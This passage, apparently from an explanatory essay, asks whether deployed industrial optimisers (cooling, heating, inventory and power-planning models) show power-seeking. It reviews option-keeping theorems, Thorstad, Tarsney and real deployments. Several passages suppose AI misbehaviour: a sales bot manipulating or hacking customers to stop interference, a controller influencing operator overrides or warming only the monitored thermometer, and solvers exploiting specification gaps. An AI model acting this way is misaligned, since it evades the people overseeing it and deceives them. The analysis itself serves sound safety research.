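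A more realistic objective requires the plant to keep a hall cool, which rules out switching the plant off and gives some value to keeping options open. Suppose a cooling controller chooses setpoints (targets, such as the chilled-water temperature, that simpler controllers try to hold) and decides which machines to keep on standby. A spare chiller on standby uses 5 kWh an hour. In any hour there is a 2 per cent chance that a running chiller will trip, and a trip with no spare ready carries a penalty equivalent to 400 kWh. Without the spare, the expected penalty is 8 kWh an hour, more than the 5 kWh that standby uses, so the controller keeps the spare ready. If the chance of a trip were 1 per cent, the expected penalty would be 4 kWh an hour, and the best plan would be to take the spare off standby.

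Keeping the chiller ready preserves options in the way the theorems describe, and it is within the controller's remit because the chiller's owner authorised the controller to run it. Every sequence of setpoints leads to some combination of temperatures, machine states and electricity use, and none brings in outside equipment.

Avoiding shutdown can be just as ordinary. Suppose a simple rule-based fallback controller takes over whenever the optimiser leaves its permitted range, and the score is worse while the fallback is running. The optimiser then scores better by staying within the range, as the engineers intended. The incentive to avoid a handover would become a problem if the optimiser could also affect the sensor that triggers it.

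### The narrow interface and the whole world

This argument depends heavily on where the model's boundary is drawn. Setpoints affect people, bills and machines outside the model, and it isn't obvious that the theorems should be applied to the interface alone.

In an online exchange about the option-keeping theorem, a critic and one of its authors debated this question with a sales chatbot as the example. In the narrow model, the state is the text written so far, and each action adds a message. No message can remove the bot's ability to send the next one, so every state has equally many continuations and power is the same everywhere. The author concluded that optimal policies in this model have no common tendency. The critic replied that the messages reach a world full of people and computers. A message that manipulated or hacked a customer might let the bot control other machines and then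 stop anyone who tried to interfere. The author answered that a complicated world isn't enough, and that someone has to show how events in it would expand or restrict what the agent can do later. If people can switch the bot off, the model should include that, and the theorem can then apply to the larger model.

The critic also pointed out that adding a permanent log of every action to any environment changes nothing that anybody cares about, yet removes the tendency to keep options open for most rewards over the enlarged states, which include the log. With the log, different histories can never lead to the same state, and the futures branch evenly. The author accepted this, but replied that realistic goals don't depend on the log, and that the tendency returns if one counts only goals that ignore it.

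Both seem to be right. The count depends on how the modeller describes the states and which rewards they consider plausible, so the theorem can't determine which model fits a given controller. Finding that out requires inspecting the controller.

The whole-world model would apply to the cooling controller only if the controller met the conditions for acting outside its assigned task. Its model or training would have to link, for example, warm halls to next year's equipment budget, and a simulator that covers only pipes and chillers contains no such link.

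The controller would also need a way to affect the wider world. Its setpoints give it a limited one, because they affect people. If complaints about warm halls lead the site manager to buy another chiller, the controller can in principle cause a purchase by letting the halls warm up, even without access to the purchasing system. Finally, its horizon would have to be long enough to include the new chiller's benefits.

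### When an acquisition pays

Suppose that extra equipment costs 100 and saves 10 a day, starting the next day. Over a horizon of H days it saves 10H, so it pays only if the horizon is longer than ten days. With a daily discount factor γ and no end date, the savings are worth

10γ + 10γ² + 10γ³ + … = 10γ/(1 − γ),

which exceeds 100 only if γ is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91.

That threshold applies to a whole day, but a controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps in a day. If its discount factor is 0.99 per step, the daily factor is 0.99^288, or about 0.055, and all future savings are worth about 0.6, against a cost of 100. To break even, the factor per step would have to be about 0.9997. An engineer who lengthens the interval between decisions from five minutes to an hour and keeps the factor at 0.99 per step makes the controller's planning horizon twelve times longer in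 hours, perhaps without noticing.

A delivery delay raises the threshold further if the optimiser pays up front. If it pays now and the first saving arrives 61 days later, γ must exceed about 0.977 a day. If it pays on delivery, 60 days from now, the threshold falls back to 0.91 because, as Bostrom noted, discounting then shrinks the cost too.

A credit for what is left at the end, like the one for the workshop's leftover brackets, can offset the effect of a short horizon. Over a single day the purchase loses 90, but if the model includes a value of 95 for the equipment at the end of the day, the net gain is 5.

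The theorem about average reward applies to the opposite extreme, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. A one-off cost doesn't affect that average, so the agent would pay any finite price for a permanent saving of 10 a day. A controller trained to minimise today's electricity bill has a very different objective, which limits how much the theorem can predict about its behaviour.

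### How much of the general claim survives

Thorstad made five objections to the theorems in 2024, all aimed at the argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Some of them become stronger or weaker when the agent is a plant controller.

His charge of premise-shifting fully applies to industrial controllers. The theorems concern options and shutdown, but the danger comes from acquiring power over people, and linking the two takes a separate argument. Keeping a spare chiller on standby doesn't show that a controller would try to acquire a second plant. His complaint about "designer neutrality" is stronger here, because the theorems assume very little about what designers do, while an industrial designer chooses both the objective and the list of actions.

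Two other objections, both from Thorstad, are weaker when applied to a plant optimiser. He objects that the theorems treat agents as "wise fools", clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe, and that these agents have no moral understanding. Those descriptions may fit a superintelligence poorly, but a plant optimiser really is a simple maximiser with no moral understanding, so moral concerns wouldn't stop it from using the neighbour's valve if it could reach it.

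His remaining objection is that simple technical changes might remove the threat. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. A plant engineer could similarly give the controller's idle mode a thousand selectable screen patterns. If defenders of the theorem accept that this would make most agents idle, then the threat is easy to remove. If they reply that a sensible agent would treat all the patterns alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. For a controller scored on electricity, the second reply is clearly right, because the meter doesn't register which pattern is on the screen.

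Thorstad also draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who asked what instrumental rationality favours if an agent's desires are random. Gallow found biases towards keeping options open, preserving one's current desires and leaving less to chance, but none towards gathering resources. In a plant, keeping options open and leaving less to chance would look like ordinary caution. Other papers criticise the thesis on different grounds. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal don't support the dangerous conclusions.

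Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replied to Gallow and Thorstad with a more general proof. He considers agents that maximise expected utility in a finite decision tree. Their goals are random, subject to three weak conditions: relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, every range of utilities has some chance of occurring, and agents almost never value all outcomes equally. If one option offers every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, plus some more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose it, and will accept at least some small sacrifice or risk to get it. More money, energy or computing power might come close to widening the range in this way, although Tarsney admits that this connection requires a lot of idealisation.

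He also proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts random agents' choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. If only one outcome is bad, the first option is better because it makes success certain, while the second gives a 5/6 chance. If only one is good, the second option is better because it gives a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. A cooling controller penalised only for overheating resembles the agent in the first case, and a process controller rewarded only for a perfect batch resembles the agent in the second. The two controllers would benefit from different kinds of power, and someone who didn't know their objectives couldn't say which kind would help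 each one more.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may be of relatively little use for agents that face many competitors in a world where seeking power has major drawbacks. Bostrom made much the same qualification, and it applies to every plant controller in service today.

### Policies that come from training

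The main theorems describe optimal policies, but engineers often install policies produced by training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that training gives the agent a goal, meaning internal representations of outcomes it favours and disfavours. Many goals would have led to the same rewards on the training data, and they call these the training-compatible goal set. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Because goals in the set can assign different values to the new states without changing any training reward, the option-keeping argument applies to the set. If every goal in it is equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

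For a cooling controller, the equivalent would be a new wing with pumps and operating modes that never appeared in training. The training data would leave the policy's preferences there largely undetermined. The agent in the proof can act on its preference because avoiding shutdown is one of its options. A controller that can only choose setpoints may have no such option, so the more immediate concern is that it might cool the new wing badly.

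*The Veto Variable* (2026) considers power-seeking proven or measured wherever either is currently possible, which includes optimal policies under symmetric rewards and reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. But it describes the result about trained agents as analytic rather than experimental, because that result replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with one about which goals training produces. It also notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, which is a reason for caution in applying any of these theorems to them. A trained plant policy may therefore lack even the modest tendencies its written objective would reward, or have others that nobody intended.

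### Checking one objective at a time

Most of the uncertainty comes from averaging over unknown objectives, so it makes sense to analyse the one the plant uses. Tom Everitt and colleagues describe their method for this, causal incentive analysis, in *Agent Incentives* (2021). The analyst draws a graph with nodes for the optimiser's decision, each variable it might affect, and the objective, then adds an arrow wherever one directly influences another. For a single decision, the optimiser can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the objective.

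In the cooling plant, the setpoint affects chiller load, which affects electricity use and therefore the score, so the objective can reward controlling chiller load. If the setpoint has no effect on the neighbour's tank, the objective gives the controller no reason to control the tank, however valuable the water would be. But the setpoint may also affect hall temperature, which may influence whether an operator overrides the controller, and an override would change electricity use and therefore the score. The objective can then reward influencing the operator. The controller might do this by keeping the hall comfortable enough that nobody intervenes, or by keeping the thermometer the operator watches at a pleasant temperature while the rest of the hall overheats.

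The engineers could remove that path by scoring the controller on the electricity that a model predicts it would have used without overrides, whether or not an override happened. The operator's decision would then have no effect on the score. But any errors in the model would become part of the objective, and the optimiser might exploit those instead.

A path in the graph shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. To measure the incentive, engineers can simulate the plant with the setpoint prevented from affecting the variable in question, and see how much the best achievable score changes. If the graph leaves out the route from warm halls through complaints to a new chiller, the analysis will miss any incentive to cause that purchase. The omission does no harm if the controller's score covers only the current day and the chiller would take two months to arrive, because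 the chiller can't affect that score.

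## What deployed controllers are told to do and allowed to touch

To draw such a graph for a real plant, an engineer needs to know what quantity the optimiser improves, which settings it can change and over what time horizon it optimises. Few companies publish all three. Those that do, along with a university that runs its own research factory, provide the best available evidence of how much scope a working controller has to acquire resources.

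### The layers of control

A large process plant usually has several layers of controllers, each slower than the one below it. The bottom layer is made up of local loops. Each loop measures one quantity, such as the temperature in a water pipe, compares it with a setpoint and moves a valve to reduce the difference, called the error. Most use proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which responds to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. A loop typically repeats this cycle at least once a second.

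One layer up, model predictive control handles several quantities at once. It uses a model of the plant to predict perhaps the next hour, finds the best sequence of moves, makes the first one and plans again from new measurements. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes it as more established than reinforcement learning in chemical processes, where operators must strictly meet many quality and safety limits. The next layer, real-time optimisation, works out every few hours which operating conditions would be most profitable at current prices. The top layer, planning, decides what to make and buy over the coming weeks, often with linear programs like the refinery model. Each layer sets targets for the one below.

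Buildings have a similar arrangement. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) describe five levels of control for heating, ventilation and air-conditioning, from sensors and valves up to a central computer that does planning and scheduling. They find four ways to add reinforcement learning: tuning an existing PID loop, replacing the loop, working alongside predictive control, or choosing the setpoints and schedules that the loops follow. These options need different amounts of authority over the equipment, and the researchers insist that engineers should have to justify their choice.

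A learned component can also be a small part of one layer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes ride-hailing company DiDi's system, in which an ordinary matching algorithm pairs drivers with passengers every two seconds. Reinforcement learning only estimates how much a driver in a given place is likely to earn by the end of the day, and that estimate is one term in the matching score. In a two-week test across five cities, drivers' income rose by about 1.3 per cent.

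The control layer a system runs in matters more for resource-seeking than its learning algorithm does. A learned replacement for a temperature loop can open a valve too far, but it can't sign a contract. Purchasing decisions are mostly made in the planning layer, so a learned system that spends money has usually been installed there.

### Three shapes of objective

Industrial objectives mostly ask an optimiser to minimise a cost, hold a target, or maximise output or profit. Only the last is open-ended.

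An objective such as minimising energy use has a limit, because a plant can't draw less than zero power. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a cooling simulator that DeepMind researchers built for training controllers. The reward they chose is 1/(W/α + 1), where W is the plant's power draw and α is a scaling constant. It reaches its maximum of 1 when W is zero. In the easiest task, with no limits on temperature, the best policy is to run no chillers at all, and all three learning algorithms they tried found it quickly. When the task was to set the chilled-water temperature, the best choice was the warmest one available. Running one or two chillers, depending on the weather, became the best policy only after the researchers added a limit on the water temperature.

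The training runs confirmed the earlier point that an energy minimiser that isn't required to cool will turn the cooling off. A cost minimiser could still take cold water from the neighbouring offices if it controlled the valve, but only as much as lowered the bill.

Most local control loops hold a measurement at a target. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the example of a rooftop unit that keeps its supply air at 55°F (about 13°C) all year by adjusting the valves on its heating and cooling coils. Once the reading matches the setpoint, the loop has no error left to correct. Bostrom's worry that an AI would endlessly recount its output to be surer it had met its target doesn't apply here, because a PID loop responds to a sensor reading and doesn't estimate the chance that the reading is wrong.

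Profit and output have no such stopping point, but the available actions can limit how far a controller pursues them. Rawat describes a Chinese budget hotel chain that used reinforcement learning to raise revenue. The learned part chose among average discounts of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and a conventional optimiser then divided the rooms among booking channels. The system could not add rooms, even though more revenue would always have been better. In a 2015 trial at five hotels, revenue per available room rose by 11.8 per cent.

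### Choosing among 100,000 settings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented industrial controller of this kind, which ran the cooling plants of two sites for DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. In each plant, chillers cool the water that circulates through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The reward for each five-minute step is minus the energy the plant used in that step.

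Every five minutes, the controller goes through the following steps:

1. It reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. The engineers selected these from 176 that were available.
2. It generates candidate actions. Each one is a list of 12 values, including a water temperature between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C) for each of three chillers, the number of pumps to run and the flow of water to the towers. It applies 59 constraints on these values as it goes and keeps at most 100,000 candidates.
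3. Ten neural networks, which the engineers retrain every day on the plant's own data, predict the average power draw over the next 15 minutes for every candidate. They also predict the highest or lowest reading relevant to each of 24 limits on measurements, such as a maximum water temperature.
4. It discards every candidate that the networks expect to break one of the 24 limits. The more the networks disagree about a reading, the wider the safety margin it applies.
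5. It picks the candidate with the lowest predicted power draw, after adding a penalty for disagreement. In 5 per cent of steps it instead draws at random from the remaining candidates, favouring ones that look efficient but uncertain, so that the networks get more varied data.

The controller outputs setpoints and on–off commands. The building's existing management system checks them, changes them if necessary and passes them on to the equipment. An operator has to flip a switch before the plant will accept them. If the controller breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or finds no permitted action, a fallback controller with Trane's usual rules takes over.

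The 15-minute look-ahead was too short for deciding how many chillers to run. To prevent wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a sensible decision needed a two-hour forecast. The engineers used handwritten rules for that decision instead of the learned part. They also excluded the order in which chillers start and stop from the learned part's control, because its effects unfold over weeks. The decisions they removed were therefore the ones with the longest-lasting consequences, where accepting a worse result now for a later gain would have mattered most.

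Luo and colleagues tested the controller for about three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Control alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules, which Trane had tuned beforehand, making them harder to beat. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy than the rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it kept within the limits about as often. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines were already running near capacity.

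Some of the saving came from heavy use of equipment allotted to the controller. It often ran the cooling towers at higher power to produce colder water, which reduced the chillers' power draw by more than the towers' increased.

The controller's response to a mismatch between two sensors is harder to classify. One limit capped the supply water at 45°F, as measured by a master sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the master, so setting the chiller to 45°F produced water that the master measured at 43°F. The controller set the chiller to 47°F instead, which brought the master reading to 45°F and saved energy. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the master sensor was accurate. If that sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the controller would have scored just as well by exploiting a specification gap, because the recorded temperature would have met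 the limit while the water was warmer than the managers intended.

### When people loosened the limits

The 59 and 24 constraints came from long discussions among the engineers, Trane and the facility managers. The managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but nobody had ever asked them to write every limit as an inequality, and they couldn't list them all in advance. Some limits were also complicated. One temperature limit used several nested maximums and minimums to combine half a dozen measurements and values chosen by the managers.

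The resulting list was sometimes too strict. In some control steps, the filters removed every candidate action. The engineers traced the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them. They also regularly compared the controller's choices with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules had produced an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it, so the engineers relaxed those constraints too.

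The controller's freedom therefore grew during the project because people saw that a limit was increasing energy use and loosened it, much as a manager might act on a shadow price. The controller had no incentive to bring this about, since its predictions covered only 15 minutes and a looser limit would have come long after that. A controller that planned months ahead and was scored on the same energy bill could in principle gain by making its limits look expensive.

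A more immediate concern is that both checks could reveal only limits that were too tight. A limit that is missing or too loose lowers the energy bill, and staff will notice it only if they see a consequence they dislike. To guard against this, the engineers monitored the controller closely, added rules of thumb to reduce violations, and could switch it off whenever they or Trane felt uneasy. Using the old rules as the standard for relaxing a limit was also sensible, because those rules had already run the same plant. That standard is less reassuring for combinations of settings the old rules had never tried, which produced much of the saving.

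### A heating network in simulation and in reality

The heating network at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt gives its controller far fewer choices. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse the controller's performance in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*. The network has two gas-burning units that produce heat and electricity, a boiler, and a hot-water store that the controller can charge or discharge. Each of the four has three settings, so the controller chooses from at most 81 combinations every three minutes. It can't stop a heat-and-power unit that has been running for less than three hours.

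The reward is a weighted sum of costs and penalties. The costs are money spent on electricity, gas and maintenance. The penalties are for missing the target temperature, switching machines on, running them too briefly and training episodes that end early. Nobody knows exactly what a missing degree of heat is worth in euros, so the researchers set the weights using the performance of the factory's existing rules as a guide. Training episodes covered a week, long enough to include the daily and weekly cycles in energy prices and demand. The researchers chose the discount factor by trying different values.

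The factory's automation system monitors the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank. If the temperature falls below 45°C or rises above 85°C during production, the old rules take over until it is back in range, and then the learned controller resumes automatically.

In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller did better than the rules on cost, supply temperature, efficiency and emissions. In three-day tests on the real network, it did better only on emissions.

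| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

Three days is a short test, and the tanks started at different temperatures in the two real runs, so the small difference in cost may mean little. The temperature shortfall, about three times as large as under the rules, is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers had calibrated their simulator against the real network, and its gas and electricity totals over two days came within about 6 per cent of the measurements. But some calibrated values ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the model was missing something.

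The learned controller behaved oddly in both settings. It kept the hot-water store constantly active, often switching between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat-and-power unit. Lademann and colleagues explain that using the store this way slowed changes in the network's temperature, which helped keep operation stable but did not take advantage of cheap electricity. They blame missing forecasts, the reward weights and a discount factor that undervalued later savings.

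The reward penalised episodes that ended early, so training favoured stability. This may be the closest that a real plant has come to the shutdown avoidance in the power-seeking theorems, and the resulting behaviour was to repeatedly charge and discharge a tank of hot water. The controller also left a whole generating unit idle, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to use more equipment.

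### A controller that moves the valves

The cooling and heating controllers choose targets for simpler controllers to follow. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, used a learned controller to adjust valves directly. It announced in March 2022 that the controller had run a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days in a row at a plant of the chemical company JSR. Staff had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional control methods didn't work on this column.

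The controller had to keep the product within its quality standard and the liquid in the column at a suitable level, while using as much waste heat as possible. These aims combine fixed targets with saving energy, and none of them rewards unlimited output. A year later, Yokogawa reported that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had adopted the system permanently, and that the system had cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual operation. Manual operation is a weaker baseline than Trane's tuned rules. The announcements describe the aims only in general terms, without a reward function or a horizon, so nobody outside the companies can analyse the controller's incentives as the cooling paper allows.

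### Systems that place orders

Inventory systems are the best place to look for acquisition, because they are built to buy things. Amazon's system also has an open-ended objective. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward in each period as the cash from sales minus the cost of new orders. Suppose a retailer with empty shelves orders 120 kettles at €20, receives them at once and sells 100 at €30. The reward is €600. If the retailer had ordered only 100, it would have been €1,000. The other 20 kettles may sell later, but discounting makes that income worth less, and some may never sell.

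For each product, the policy outputs a single quantity to order from the supplier or, if negative, to return. Its objective is the discounted sum of rewards over an unlimited future, the longest horizon of any system described here. The unit price in the published formula stays the same however large the order, as in the unbounded workshop, but demand limits how much is worth buying because unsold stock brings in no cash.

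Amazon's training method narrows the policy's incentives further. Madeka and colleagues replay past demand, prices, costs and delivery times, and assume that the policy's orders affect none of them. This lets them test any ordering policy on historical data, but it also means that training can't reward the policy for influencing a supplier or a competitor. Amazon's real orders probably do affect suppliers, because it is such a large customer.

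The learned policies sometimes held more stock than the policy they were compared with, and sometimes less. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three live trials at "a large e-retailer", each lasting several months, that compared the same method with an existing policy that orders up to a target level. In the first trial, the learned policy held 15.2 per cent less stock. In the other two it held 11.1 and 3.3 per cent more, and the reward rose by 3.5 and 2.7 per cent respectively. The first trial used a different model of how deliveries arrive, which may explain why its result went the other way. Holding 11 per cent more stock is acquisition in the everyday sense, but the policy was making heavy use of a budget that the retailer had given it to buy stock. Amazon's researchers have since developed the method further. *Structure-Informed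 Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) builds known features of optimal ordering into the network, partly to make its decisions easier to interpret.

The largest recent deployment is at Alibaba. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 a single learned policy was ordering stock for everything Alibaba itself sells on its shopping site Tmall. That is more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million product-warehouse combinations.

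Alibaba trains its ordering policy to balance two aims: reducing the share of days on which a product runs out, and reducing the average number of days that stock sits in the warehouse. In one published round of training, it treated a one-percentage-point cut in the share of days as worth about two fewer days in the warehouse. The policy is therefore penalised for hoarding stock as well as for ordering too little. For each product and warehouse, it sets a target for total stock and orders the difference. If the target is 500 units and 420 are in the warehouse or on the way, it orders 80. Xie and colleagues found that ordering through a target speeds up training, but they point out that it doesn't restrict the policy, because the network can output whatever target produces the order it would otherwise have placed. Alibaba trains the policy on 90-day histories and aims to retrain it every six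 weeks.

In a pilot in July 2024, the share of days with a stockout fell by 0.83 percentage points and stock spent 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse. Alibaba had chosen products with stock problems, so those figures probably exaggerate the usual benefit. After a much wider rollout in April 2025, imported products spent one day less in the warehouse, and domestic products two days less, than in Alibaba's simulation of the old system, with no noticeable change in stockouts. According to Rawat, Alibaba estimates that the policy has reduced its inventory by about 350 million renminbi. This learned optimiser controls purchases across a whole business, and it has reduced the stock held because its objective counts stock as a cost.

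### Who reports these cases

Very little of this evidence is public, and most of it comes from the organisations that built the systems. Rawat looked across several industries and found that deployments are rare and few are adequately documented. Nearly all the confirmed ones come from a handful of very large technology companies. These deployments typically give the learned part a narrow job inside a system that already worked, and their measured gains range from a fraction of a per cent to a few per cent.

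Even well-known cases can be hard to verify. Chervonyi and colleagues cite a 40 per cent cut in the energy used to cool Google's data centres as an example of reinforcement learning, and Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there. Rawat declines to count the data centres as an example without a public primary source showing a reinforcement-learning controller in operation.

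Trane, Google and DeepMind staff wrote the cooling paper, and Amazon employees wrote most of *Deep Inventory Management*. Academics and Alibaba staff wrote *DeepStock*, which omits details for confidentiality. The one clear account of a learned controller doing worse than the rules it replaced comes from university researchers. Companies have less reason to publish such results, so the published record probably makes learned controllers look more successful than they are.

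None of these sources reports a controller trying to act outside its remit, but such an attempt could hardly have shown up in the controllers' outputs. The cooling controller outputs 12 values within fixed ranges, the Darmstadt controller picks from 81 combinations, and the inventory policies produce order quantities. None of these controllers can use its outputs to request a bigger budget or a login to another system, although products built on language models may have much wider interfaces. The absence of reported attempts is therefore good evidence about how engineers build these systems but weak evidence about what the same algorithms would do with more access.

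A controller with such narrow outputs could still exert influence indirectly, through people or suppliers, and this would be much harder to spot. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Lademann and colleagues describe testing whether their controller's choices changed how often operators stepped in. If a retailer's steady large orders led a supplier to build another warehouse and deliver faster, the ordering policy would benefit, but its log would contain only ordinary orders.

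## How optimisers exploit gaps in plant, traffic and energy models

Narrow outputs make it hard for a controller to act outside its task, but it can still exploit gaps within the task. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested could set only 12 values, yet it found a questionable saving. Two sensors disagreed, and whether the saving was legitimate depended on which one was right. Such gaps can be in a constraint, the reward, or the model an optimiser uses to predict the effects of its actions. Most published cases come from planning models and simulations, where odd results harm nobody and researchers can freely publish the details.

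### Meeting a renewable target by wasting power

Many governments have set targets for the renewable share of electricity, and researchers add these targets as constraints to models that plan the cheapest power system. Kittel and Schill (2021), in *Renewable Energy Targets and Unintended Storage Cycling*, found that under most ways of writing the constraint, the planned system costs less if it wastes electricity.

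Their own model calculates how much wind, solar, coal, gas and storage capacity to build, and how to run it in every hour of a year, at the lowest total cost. In some hours the wind turbines and solar panels could generate more than customers use. The obvious response is to turn down the surplus generation, which is called curtailment. Curtailed power never enters the grid, so it doesn't count towards the renewable total, but power that goes into storage does, including the part lost as heat.

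Suppose customers use 100 MWh in one of these hours, and a storage plant can take in 10 MWh and return 80 per cent of it. Renewables could generate 100 MWh, with the rest of their potential output curtailed. But the solver can also have them generate 102 MWh, sending 92 to customers and 10 into storage, while drawing 8 MWh back out of storage in the same hour. Customers still receive 100 MWh, but the renewable total is 2 MWh higher without any new turbines.

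In another example from Kittel and Schill, charging and discharging are each 80 per cent efficient. If 10 MWh go in, 8 MWh reach the store and 6.4 MWh come out. If the storage plant is also scheduled to discharge a full 10 MWh in the same hour, the other 3.6 MWh must come from energy stored earlier, which took 3.6 ÷ 0.64 = 5.625 MWh from the grid to store. Altogether, 15.625 MWh went in and 10 MWh came out, so 5.625 MWh turned into heat. In the hour itself, the plant takes 10 MWh from the grid and returns 10 MWh, so customers get no more electricity than if it were switched off.

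They tested 12 versions of the constraint in a simplified model of the German power sector with an 80 per cent target. Four wordings set either a minimum renewable share or a maximum conventional share, measured against either demand or generation. They combined each wording with three rules about who makes up for storage losses. The wording made little difference, but whether the waste occurred depended on the rule about losses.

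| Rule for storage losses | Credit towards the target for wasting 2 MWh | Wasteful cycling | Carbon emissions, compared with full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables need not cover them | 2 MWh | yes | 25% higher |
| Renewables cover 80% of them | 0.4 MWh | yes, and most often | 6% higher |
| Renewables cover all of them | nothing | no | – |

Emissions rise because a model that can meet the target partly by wasting energy builds less wind capacity and burns more coal when the wind drops. Part of the rise, however, occurs because any rule that lets coal and gas cover some of the losses also requires less renewable generation, so the percentages overstate the effect of the cycling.

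Making renewables cover 80 per cent of the losses matches the way governments usually define their targets. It produced the most cycling, because each wasted megawatt-hour then helped only a fifth as much and the plan needed more of them. This partial repair reduced the damage even though it made the odd behaviour more common, so anyone who only counted the odd hours would have thought it had backfired.

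Kittel and Schill recommend requiring renewables to cover all the losses. This is slightly too strict, since a model with an 80 per cent target ends up at 81.16 per cent by the usual definition, but they consider the difference acceptable. They advise against raising the assumed running cost of storage until the waste no longer saves money, because the false cost would also distort how much storage the model builds. A cap or a price on carbon emissions also works, because neither rewards renewable power that meets no demand. They warn that similar waste could reappear wherever a model includes losses, for instance if it sends surplus power along transmission lines just to lose some of it.

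All of this happens in planning models, and Kittel and Schill state that the mechanism "does not relate to real-world storage applications". The exploit belongs in grade 2, exploiting a gap inside the remit, because the solver changed only variables that the modellers had given it. It mostly reduced the amount of equipment in the plan, which included less wind capacity and a smaller energy store. But in the versions that ignored losses, the plan also included slightly more charging capacity, which allowed it to waste more energy. This is a very small case of acquiring equipment to exploit a gap, and it occurred in a model designed to choose equipment.

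The artefact would have real consequences through people who trust the results. For example, a ministry that relied on an affected model could plan too few turbines. Kittel and Schill list 18 European models, and developers or users confirmed seeing the artefact in 12 of them. As far as Kittel and Schill could tell, nobody had described it in print.

### Batteries that charge and discharge at once

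Battery owners can run into a similar gap when the electricity price falls below zero and sellers pay buyers to take power. Scheduling models treat charging and discharging as separate quantities, and many leave out the rule that a battery can't do both at once because including it makes the problem harder to solve.

If the price is −€10 per MWh and a full battery loses 10 per cent of the energy when charging and again when discharging, the solver schedules 1 MWh of charging and 0.81 MWh of discharging in the same hour. Charging adds 0.9 MWh to the battery and discharging removes 0.9 MWh, so it stays full. In the model, the owner receives €10 for the power taken and pays €8.10 for the power returned, a profit of €1.90 for turning 0.19 MWh into heat. No real battery can carry out this plan. *Pricing and Remunerating Electricity Storage Flexibility Using Virtual Links* (2022) finds the same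 incentive in a model for clearing an entire electricity market, and notes that storage without losses would remove it.

At positive prices the same plan would lose money, so leaving out the rule does no harm. *Sufficient Conditions for the Exact Relaxation of Complementarity Constraints for Storages* (2023) notes that most published tests for whether modellers can safely omit it assume that prices never fall below zero. In the real-time market of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, nearly 10 per cent of prices were negative in February 2022. More renewable generation and congested power lines had turned a safe simplification into a specification gap without any change to the models.

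In *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation of the Energy Storage Scheduling Problem*, Prat, Lusby and Pinson (2025) show that in an hour with a negative price, a model without the rule against simultaneous charging and discharging schedules both together unless its best plan has the battery charging, or discharging, at full power for the whole hour. The problem therefore tends to arise when the battery would fill up before the negative prices end.

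The researchers tried this with 2023 prices from a Danish market zone, where the longest run of negative prices lasted 32 hours. A battery that needed about 31 hours to fill charged and discharged at the same time in the first and last hours of that run. A battery that needed nearly 33 hours didn't do this until they extended the schedule back by 11 hours to include an earlier run of negative prices. To prevent the problem, they add a yes-or-no variable that forces a choice between charging and discharging. They add it only for the hours with negative prices so that the model stays quick to solve.

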